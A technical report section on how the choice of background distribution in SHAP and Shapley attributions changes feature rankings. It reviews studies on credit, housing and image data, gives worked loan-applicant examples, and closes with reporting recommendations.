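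The limits allow for the worst possible model, but an analyst can sometimes calculate exactly how far a score can move for a particular model. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* for classifiers with independent binary features. The background then consists of one number per feature, the probability that it is 1.

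Their example has three features, x, y and z. The classifier outputs 1 if at most one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The instance is (0, 0, 0), so keeping z means fixing it at 0. An absent z is 1 with probability p_z, and this changes the output only if exactly one of x and y is 1. The chance of that is p_x + p_y − 2p_x p_y if both are absent, p_y if only x is kept, p_x if only y is kept, and 0 if both are kept. With the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the score is

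$$\phi_z=\tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y)$$

The scores below are for p_x = p_y = 1/2.

| p_z | φ_x | φ_y | φ_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

When most of the population has z = 1, the instance's value of 0 is unusual and z ranks first, but z ranks last when few people have z = 1.

The formula never multiplies a probability by itself, so the score is linear in each probability when the others are fixed. This holds for every model of this kind. If an analyst knows each probability only to within a range, the possible backgrounds form a box. From any point in the box, the analyst can move each probability in turn to one end of its range without lowering the score, and this leads to a corner. The highest score is therefore always found at a corner, and by the same argument so is the lowest. If all three probabilities lie between 1/4 and 3/4,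 the eight corners give a range for φ_z of 0.05 to 0.28.

With d features there are 2^d corners, and choosing the best end for each feature separately does not work because the best end for one feature can depend on the choices for the others. In the example, raising p_x raises the score of z if p_y is below 3/4 and lowers it if p_y is above 3/4.

Cifuentes and colleagues prove that finding the extremes is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. By contrast, the score of a decision tree under one known distribution of independent features is quick to compute. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some k points in a network touch all of its links. Cifuentes and colleagues build a classifier with a feature for each point, and setting that feature's probability to 0 represents choosing the point. The score falls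 slightly for each chosen point and sharply for each link with neither end chosen. It reaches a certain threshold only if k points are enough, so a fast method for finding the highest score would also solve vertex cover.

Similar hardness results hold for deciding whether a score can change sign within the box and whether one feature always outranks another. With eight features, however, the box has only 256 corners, so a computer can check them all.

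### A test on California housing data

Cifuentes and colleagues applied the method to the California Housing data (20,640 rows, eight features). They made each of the seven numerical features binary by splitting it at its mean, and reduced the location category to inland or not. They then trained a decision tree that predicted whether the median house value was above average with 80% accuracy.

To simulate an analyst who is unsure of the population, they drew five samples of the rows and recorded how often each feature was 1 in each sample. Each feature's range extended one standard deviation either side of the median of its five frequencies. They computed every score at all 256 corners of the box formed by these ranges, for each of 20 randomly chosen instances.

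With samples of 12.8% of the rows, the choice of distribution affected the full feature ranking for 10 of the 20 instances. With samples of 6.4%, it affected the top three features for 4.

The result is more surprising because these samples are large. A 12.8% sample contains about 2,600 rows, enough to estimate a feature's frequency to within about one percentage point. If such small changes can reorder features, those features probably had nearly equal scores. A user may read "latitude, then longitude" as a meaningful order when a slightly different sample would reverse it.

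For one instance, with samples of 0.4% (about 80 rows), closeness to the ocean scored higher than median income at 252 of 256 corners and lower at the other four. With samples of 6.4%, closeness to the ocean ranked first at every corner. The order of latitude and longitude still varied at that size, with latitude ranking lower at 179 corners.

Two features' ranges can overlap even if their ranking never changes, because a change in the background can move both scores together. For the same instance, with the small samples, the range for housing age overlapped those for longitude, latitude and population, yet housing age outranked all three at every corner. To find out whether a ranking can change, the analyst needs to calculate the difference between the two scores at each corner.

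An instance counts toward the 10 out of 20 if any distribution in the box changes its ranking, even if that requires all eight estimates to be off by a full standard deviation in particular directions. The figure is therefore not the probability that two analysts would disagree. With only 20 instances, the share for the whole dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

Converting the features to yes-or-no values limits the result further. The distribution of such a feature is fully described by how often the value is "yes", so the test can't measure the effect of a wider spread, a longer tail or a different shape. The conversion can also change the explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), grouping ages into ranges made the age score negligible for a 22-year-old in US survey data on public health coverage, because 22 no longer stood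 out as an unusually low value.

Every distribution in the box also treats latitude and longitude as independent, which is unrealistic because California slants from north-west to south-east, so the two are strongly related. The test therefore doesn't cover the difference between whole rows and shuffled columns, or between marginal and conditional draws.

### Six baselines on five datasets

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared different kinds of background, which they call baselines. The six kinds were:

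- a constant, such as zero
- the observation farthest from the instance
- a blurred copy of the instance, which mixes each value with those in neighbouring columns
- normal draws centred on the instance
- uniform draws over each feature's valid range
- an expectation over a sample of training rows

They tested these on data about human movement (561 features), card fraud (30), crime in US communities (100), spam (57) and reoffending (11). They explained a support vector machine with Kernel SHAP, and a small neural network with three other attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients.

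For each combination, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell. A steep fall suggests that the attributions identified features the model relied on.

Averaged over the datasets, the constant, blurred, normal and expectation baselines performed similarly well. The uniform and farthest-observation baselines did worse, often little or no better than a random baseline. No baseline was best on every dataset, and on the fraud data all of them did about equally well.

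Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions identify important features better when the baseline follows the data more closely. The poor result for uniform draws fits this, since uniform replacements also produced the most unrealistic inputs in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The good result for a constant baseline of zero is less surprising because Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features, which made zero their mean.

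Their explanation is less convincing for the normal baseline, which was drawn from a neighbourhood of the instance rather than from the population. As derived earlier, averaging many such draws gives scores that mostly reflect curvature. Averaging only a few would not fully cancel the effect of the slopes, so steep features would still tend to get scores that are large in absolute value, which may be why the normal baseline did well.

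The study is better evidence about which baselines to avoid than about how far rankings move. If several features carry similar information, two baselines can rank the features quite differently and still produce the same fall in F1. The results may also depend on the noise that replaces the features, as VARSHAP's rankings did.

### The same applicants, two reference groups

A more direct test is to explain the same predictions under two backgrounds and count how often the top feature changes. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) does this for declined credit applicants, using data simulated to resemble credit-bureau records.

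One study trained a model made of many decision trees to predict default, and arranged the features into six groups, such as late payments and revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts). It explained 400 declined applicants in each of five simulated datasets, comparing each applicant with two backgrounds of 50 people whose scores had just passed the bank's cut-off. One background was drawn at random, and the other contained the people most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees placed them in the same leaf.

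Replacing the random reference group with the similar one changed the top-ranked feature group for 32% of applicants. The median rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. Sudjianto and Burakov also kept the random reference group and replaced the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula. That changed the top-ranked feature group for only 7% of applicants, so the choice of reference group mattered much more than errors in the model.

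Changing the background would have given nearly a third of applicants a different main reason, but the average scores barely reflect this. The average for late payments fell from 0.85 to 0.74, and the average for revolving credit rose from 0.42 to 0.46.

The table shows the scores for one applicant, in log-odds of default. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because its change was especially large.

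| Feature group | Random reference group | Similar reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit applications | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of its members had any late payments, so late payments account for the difference. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so revolving credit use becomes the main reason. The totals are almost equal, so you can't tell from the size of the gap that the reasons have changed.

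Part of the 32% is probably sampling error, since each background had only 50 people. For a model of radiotherapy risk in breast cancer, *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* reports a mean rank correlation of 0.59 between explanations that used different random backgrounds of 30 cases. But sampling alone does not explain the change in ranking for the applicant in the table, because the two reference groups differ in exactly the features that swapped ranks.

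### Backgrounds without impossible rows

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) tested a background that respects rules in the data. Many tables contain columns that determine others. For example, a person's age may determine their life stage (young, middle or older). Ordinary SHAP can combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". RelShap prevents this by setting life stage to "middle" whenever a coalition keeps an age of 35. It fills columns that no rule determines with values from training rows.

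For example, suppose the model is αx₁ + βx₂ and x₁ determines x₂. If x₂ enters first, it adds β(x₂ − m₂), where m₂ is its mean. If it enters second, it adds nothing, because keeping x₁ has already fixed its value. Feature 2 therefore keeps half its ordinary score, and feature 1 gets the other half. Like a conditional background, this approach credits a feature for information about another column, but it needs only the rule, not an estimate of a probability distribution.

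In Lee and colleagues' small loan example, life stage has the highest Kernel SHAP score, 0.23. Under RelShap, life stage scores zero and age ranks first. The researchers computed both sets of scores exactly, using every coalition and every background row, so the change does not come from sampling.

They then compared ordinary and rule-respecting backgrounds on nine datasets, including German credit data, two sets of customer records and a speed-dating survey. They used four kinds of model and explained up to 200 instances per dataset. On datasets where the only rules were that some columns determine others, ordinary SHAP methods broke at least one rule in 64% to 74% of coalitions.

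Lee and colleagues measured how much the top three features changed using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Replacing one of three features gives 0.5, and replacing two gives 0.8. The average distance was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on which rules they enforced, so typically about one of the three features changed. On TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, the distance reached 0.91 to 0.96 with two of the estimation methods, meaning almost the entire top three changed.

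Some of this disagreement is probably estimation error. Lee and colleagues estimated the same attributions with three methods. Large changes were most common with simple random sampling of coalitions and least common with Kernel SHAP. If the rules alone caused the changes, the choice of method should make little difference. But the ranking also changed on a dataset small enough for exact calculation.

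### Training data or the full dataset

Lee and colleagues argue that using the training rows or the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions. They don't test this claim, but a short calculation supports it for a random split.

Suppose a dataset has N rows and a random 80% of them form the training set. By the sampling formula given earlier, the typical difference between a feature's score under the training rows and under the full dataset is

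$$\text{sd}\big[\phi_j(x;Z)\big]\,\sqrt{\frac{1-0.8}{0.8\,N}}=\frac{\text{sd}\big[\phi_j(x;Z)\big]}{2\sqrt N}$$

In the earlier age example, with 1,000 rows, switching from the training set to the full dataset would typically move the score by about half a point, or roughly a sixth of the standard error from a sample of 100 rows.

The claim depends on a random split. If a bank trains its model on older records and its newer applicants are different, the training rows will not have the same distribution as the full dataset. Lee and colleagues exclude such shifts from their claim and cite earlier work in which deliberately skewed backgrounds seriously distorted SHAP explanations.

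The claim also doesn't cover the other choices an analyst makes, such as replacing rows with a fitted normal, shuffling columns, conditioning on the kept features or comparing an applicant with a selected group. Each can change the distribution even if every row comes from the training set. For example, the k-means summaries in Hwang and colleagues' tests came from the training data and still shifted scores. In Lee and colleagues' own experiments, the ordinary and rule-respecting backgrounds both drew on training rows but often produced different top features.

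Even with a random split, the choice of which rows to use can matter for methods that look up rows matching the kept features. A rare value in the instance may occur in the full dataset but not in the training rows, so the method finds no match. Lee and colleagues list this as a possible problem with their default, which finds rules in the full dataset but fills in values from the training rows.

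## Matching the background to the question asked

An analyst can justify a background by stating which comparison they want explained. A Shapley attribution explains why the model's output for one input differs from its outputs for a reference population, which is the background. Merrick and Taly call this a contrastive explanation. They take the idea from cognitive psychology, where several researchers argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one.

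What counts as normal depends on who wants the explanation. In Merrick and Taly's example, grading software gives a student's work a B+. The student probably wants to know why the work did not get an A−, so the references should be the submissions that did, not the whole class's work.

Merrick and Taly turn this into a three-step procedure they call "formulate, approximate, explain". The analyst writes down a contrastive question that specifies the references, computes attributions against a sample of them, and then summarises the results. The results can be summarised by group instead of as a single average. In the bicycle model, the hour of day had an average attribution of only 3. When Merrick and Taly grouped the background rows by the attributions those rows produced, the hour's attribution was −247 against one group of mostly busy hours and +140 against a group of mostly quiet ones.

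A test of the choice of references used a model of loan default trained on Lending Club data. The model gave a rejected applicant a score of 0.28, which was explained relative to all applications and then relative to accepted ones only.

| | All applications | Accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
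| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Merrick and Taly say the first column would mislead a user into thinking the last three features did not matter for the rejection. The differences between the columns are too large to be sampling error, but they are modest, and the top two features are the same in both.

Vellaichamy, Sharma and colleagues (2024) give a more dramatic but less convincing example in *Context-aware SHAP for responsible feature selection*. They use points of two classes, red and blue, which an ideal classifier could separate using feature 1 alone. With all the points as the background, they report average absolute scores of 0 for feature 1 and 5.45 × 10⁻¹⁷ for feature 2, and conclude that feature 2 ranks first. With only the correctly classified blue points as the background, the scores are 4.613 and 0.785, so feature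 1 ranks first.

The first ranking is really a tie, because 5.45 × 10⁻¹⁷ is a rounding error. Average absolute scores cannot be this small for a classifier that separates the classes, since each point's scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for that point and its average output. Signed scores do average zero when the same rows serve as instances and background, so the reported values are probably averages of signed scores. The example shows how positive and negative scores can cancel, but it doesn't show a background reversing a real ranking.

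### One loan applicant, three reference groups

A worked example shows how the main reason for a rejection can change. The applicant from the start of the report had a 30% predicted risk, compared with an average of 12%. Suppose that the bank's model is

$$\text{risk (\%)} = 19 + 0.5\,(\text{debts}) - 1\,(\text{credit history}) - 0.2\,(\text{income})$$

with debts as a percentage of income, credit history in years and income in thousands of pounds. The applicant has debts of 40%, a history of 3 years and an income of £30,000. Across all applicants, the three features are independent and normal, with means of 30, 12 and 50 and standard deviations of 21, 3 and 15. The bank approves anyone whose risk is below 15%. (A linear model can give negative risks, so no bank would use this one, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

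| Reference group | Average risk | Debts | Credit history | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 12.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| All approved applicants | 4.8 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 25.2 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 15.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 15.0 |

The short credit history is the main reason for the high risk when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but debt is the main reason when the comparison is with approved applicants. Compared with people who only just passed, debt is the least important of the three features. The applicant's debts are 40% of income. The average is 30% among all applicants, 18% among the approved and 35% among those who only just passed, so 40% looks very high next to the approved applicants and ordinary next to those who only just passed.

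Debt changes most because it has the most influence on who gets approved. If the analyst selects a group A by the model's output, its average output μ_A generally differs from the population average μ. In a linear model with coefficients b_j and independent normal features, the scores then change by

$$\phi_j^{A}-\phi_j^{\text{all}}=\frac{b_j^2s_j^2}{\sum_k b_k^2s_k^2}\,(\mu-\mu_A)$$

The fraction is feature j's share of the variance in the model's output. For debt, it is 86%. Standard deviations matter here because they help determine the means of the selected group, whereas they had no effect on a linear model's scores when the analyst set the means directly.

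American credit rules allow more than one of these comparisons. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's commentary on notices of credit denial, says a lender with a scoring system can select its reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for either all applicants or those at or slightly above the passing score. In an additive scoring system, these shortfalls are exactly the Shapley attributions with the corresponding group as the background.

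Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results to either of these two methods. Merrick and Taly chose to compare against the average over all approved applicants, which is not one of the two. In the worked example, that comparison would put debt first, while both listed methods put credit history first.

### Baselines on the decision boundary

The acceptance threshold is a natural reference for explaining why a bank declined an applicant. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares a declined applicant with a single point in the region where the model accepts people. This leaves open which point to use, since the model would accept many different applicants.

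Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, give a rule for choosing a baseline on the decision boundary. They call the output at which the decision changes the neutrality value. They set each feature that raises the output to percentile p of its own distribution, and each feature that lowers the output to percentile 100 − p, using the same p for all features. As p rises from 0 to 100, the output goes from its lowest value to its highest, so if it changes continuously, it must equal the neutrality value at some p.

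For the loan model, the crossing is at the 57th percentile for debts and the 43rd for history and income. The scores against this baseline are about 3.1, 8.5 and 3.5, compared with 2.4, 8.8 and 3.8 against applicants who only just passed, although the average risk is 15% in both comparisons. Izzo and colleagues' rule moves every feature by the same number of percentiles, whereas real applicants near the threshold differ from the average mainly in their debts.

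The guarantee assumes continuous feature distributions and a single-layer network in which each feature pushes the output in only one direction. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues apply the rule backwards through the layers, which produces many baselines and requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

They compared their boundary baseline with zeros, column averages, rows of data and the observation farthest from the instance. One test replaced the highest-scoring features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much its performance fell. Rows of data did best on 100 synthetic datasets, and the boundary baseline did best on 300 customers from a credit-card default dataset. In another test, only the boundary baseline made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero as it replaced more features. This is weak evidence in its favour,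 because a baseline chosen to give an output of 0.5 must produce zero confidence once it has replaced every feature.

### Similar people with the opposite outcome

A rejected applicant may care less about the threshold than about what to change. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) propose a background of counterfactuals, inputs similar to the instance that get the opposite decision. They use the 100 training rows closest to the instance among those with the opposite prediction. Unlike a normal distribution centred on the instance, this background contains only real people and excludes anyone with the same outcome as the applicant.

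As Vo and colleagues' insurance example showed, a Shapley score doesn't tell people whether to raise or lower a feature. Albini and colleagues therefore report a direction as well:

$$\tau_j=\text{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z_j]-x_j\big)$$

If similar approved people earn more on average than the applicant, the direction for income is +1. Because this direction is based on an average, it can be wrong for a model whose output rises over some values of a feature and falls over others.

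The test of the method simulates how people might act on an explanation. Each simulated person changes only the k features with the highest positive scores, moving each one in the suggested direction and dividing the effort among them at random, until the decision changes. The total distance moved is measured in percentiles. The table compares the counterfactual background with a background drawn from everyone who received the opposite prediction. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the counterfactual background led to a shorter distance, minus the percentage in which it led to a longer one.

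| Features changed | Home equity credit | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

The method usually won when people could change several features, but it lost on both credit datasets when they changed only the top one. The number of neighbours also mattered. The home equity figure was −31.7 with one neighbour and five changed features, and the wine figure was −37.0 with 1,000 neighbours.

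The comparison does not isolate the effect of the background, because the counterfactual method also gave each person an individual direction for each feature, while the other methods used one direction for everyone, based on correlations in the training data. Some of the gains may therefore come from better directions rather than better scores. The tests also involved no real applicants, so their results depend on the assumptions about how people respond.

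When the background is tailored to the model, the scores for a combined model will generally not equal the sum of the scores for its parts. The additivity axiom applies to two models only if they share a background, and people who count as counterfactuals for one model may not for another.

### Real rows with average predictions

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, considers the more general question of why a prediction differs from the model's average. The proposed background consists of real rows whose own predictions are close to that average, f₀:

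$$Q_N = P\big(X \mid f(X)=f_0\big)$$

Few rows have exactly the average prediction, f₀, so the method takes a fixed number of rows with predictions nearest to it. It then shifts this window of rows up or down until their average prediction is as close to f₀ as possible. The analyst can pass these rows to SHAP like any other background, and can also replace f₀ with a decision threshold.

The method doesn't assume that features push the output in one direction, and it doesn't require a model of how the features are distributed, but it does need enough rows near f₀. A good fraud detector might give nearly every payment a score close to 0 or 1, with an average of 0.01. The few payments with scores in between could be odd, ambiguous cases that hardly represent normal business. Hentschel recommends reporting how many rows the background contains and how far their average prediction is from f₀.

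The first test used the model f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ with two independent standard normal features. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input, (0, 0), is only 1. A baseline at the mean therefore explains the wrong gap. With 101 rows near the average prediction, the scores averaged 0.62 for feature 1 and −0.56 for feature 2 over a large set of instances. Simulated neutral rows gave nearly the same result, 0.60 and −0.53. (Each pair should sum to zero, and the small excess of 0.06 is more than chance would produce in the million instances that the paper reports.)

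Hentschel also drew the backgrounds 1,000 times. With random rows from the whole population, the average score for each feature varied by about 13% of its typical size. With simulated neutral rows, it varied by 6% for feature 1 and 11% for feature 2. The proposed background did not vary, because the same data and model always produce the same rows.

That stability doesn't make the background accurate. Among inputs with a prediction of 2, the exact average of x₂, found by numerical integration, is 0.45, but the 101 selected rows averaged about 0.56. The error of 0.10 is typical for a random draw of 101 neutral rows. As with k-means, selecting the rows by a fixed rule makes the error repeatable but doesn't remove it. An analyst could also make a random background repeatable by saving its rows.

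The second test used 1,797 small images of handwritten digits and a neural network that classified 98% of the test images correctly. Hentschel measured how far the network's average output on each background was from its average output on the data.

| Background | Distance from the average output | Overlap of the top ten pixels between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 2.13 | 100% |
| Mean image | 0.83 | 100% |
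| 100 random images | 0.27 | 92% |
| 100 simulated neutral images | 0.28 | 93% |
| 100 real images near the average output | 0.16 | 100% |

The proposed background came closest to the average output, and it was the only multi-image background that gave identical explanations every time. Hentschel designed it to have both properties, so the test confirms that the construction works on real data. The test doesn't measure whether the explanations are more useful or accurate.

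### Whether the question determines the background

Hentschel argues that the attribution question should determine the background, and that the right background follows from the prediction level the question implies. The first part is good advice, but the second is too strong, because many backgrounds can have the same prediction level. Hentschel acknowledges that two backgrounds with the same average prediction can give different scores.

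The synthetic model shows how different they can be. The scores below are for the instance (−1, 0.3), whose prediction is 4.3.

| Background | Average output | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input (0, 0) | 1 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Whole population | 2 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Single point (1.62, 1.62) | 2 | 3.62 | −1.32 |
| Single point (−0.62, −0.62) | 2 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| Inputs with a prediction of exactly 2 | 2 | 2.45 | −0.15 |

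The gap to be explained is 2.3 for each of the last four backgrounds, but feature 2's attribution is positive under some and negative under others. Hentschel uses the point (1.62, 1.62) to represent Izzo and colleagues' approach and criticises the point for being far from most of the data. But the model is not monotonic in x₁, so Izzo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, and the same percentile rule also leads to the second point, which is much closer to the centre.

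The question "Why is this prediction above average?" can therefore mean at least two things. The analyst may be comparing the instance with the whole population, which includes people with very high and very low predictions, or with the neutral rows, whose predictions are all near the average. Both comparisons give the same scores for a linear model with normal features, because the neutral rows then have the same feature means as the population. For other models, the analyst has to say which comparison they intend.

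The same ambiguity affects thresholds. When Sudjianto and Burakov compared one applicant with two groups who had only just passed, the main reason depended on which group they used. Limiting the comparison to people who had only just passed and had similar payment histories would have settled the reasons.

Choosing sensible references also does not prevent unrealistic hybrids, since each hybrid still combines the instance's values with someone else's. Hentschel notes that the proposal controls only the reference rows and leaves the choice between marginal and conditional draws to the analyst. The counterfactual background uses people similar to the instance, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

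Some questions need a different calculation. An applicant might ask how much their credit-card use reveals about their chance of default, given everything else on their record. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this by comparing the odds of default with and without that information. If people with the same remaining record have a 10% risk, and the applicant's card use raises it to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. This ratio describes borrowers' risk of default, while a Shapley attribution against approved applicants divides up a difference between scores. Card use could account for much of that difference and still add little information about risk if late payments already reveal the same financial trouble.

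### Choosing and reporting a background in practice

Software documentation has begun to advise users to choose the background deliberately. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, the guide for Amazon's SageMaker service, calls the choice "crucial" and describes two kinds of baseline. An uninformative baseline represents an average case, such as the median of each numerical column and the most common value of each categorical one. An informative baseline represents a comparison the user chooses, such as college applicants from a similar demographic background to the rejected applicant whose result is being explained.

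The guide suggests giving the baseline the same demographic attributes as the instance, to focus on the other features. This baseline suits a question about what the applicant could change, but it cannot show whether demographic attributes affected the decision, because a feature with the same value in both always scores zero. If the user supplies no baseline, SageMaker computes one by clustering the data, so a user can get an explanation without choosing a comparison.

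Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They want studies to publish these assumptions, including the value function and the reference, with the scores. If the background is part of the estimand, as Hwang and colleagues hold, a score without a named background is an estimate of an unspecified quantity. People can also choose a background in bad faith, so readers need enough detail to judge the choice.

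For a tabular model, a useful description would cover:

- the question, in the form "why this output instead of the outputs for these people?"
- where the background rows came from, how the analyst selected them, and how many there are
- the average output over those rows, which shows the size of the gap that the scores divide
- whether the absent features depend on the kept ones, and whether the scores explain a probability, log-odds or a decision
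- the sampling error of each score

The number of background rows can change what a reader concludes. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, the hour of day had an average score of −10 with 100 background rows, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Merrick and Taly also recommend checking how widely the scores vary between individual background rows before relying on an average.

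A confidence interval applies only to the chosen background, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with other backgrounds that fit the question and report the range of each score. Across the three reference groups, the loan applicant's credit history contributes 8.8 to 9.5 points, and debts contribute 2.4 to 11.2. The bank could safely say that the short credit history raised the predicted risk by about 9 points, but it would have to name the reference group when saying how much the debts mattered.

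The three debt scores are exact answers to different questions, so this range is not a confidence interval, and averaging the scores would not give a better estimate. The range covers only the backgrounds that the analyst tried, whereas Cifuentes and colleagues calculate ranges over every distribution in a box, so the choice of backgrounds also needs a justification. Adding a uniform background that nobody would defend widens the range without improving the explanation, and trying three random samples of the same population tests only sampling error.
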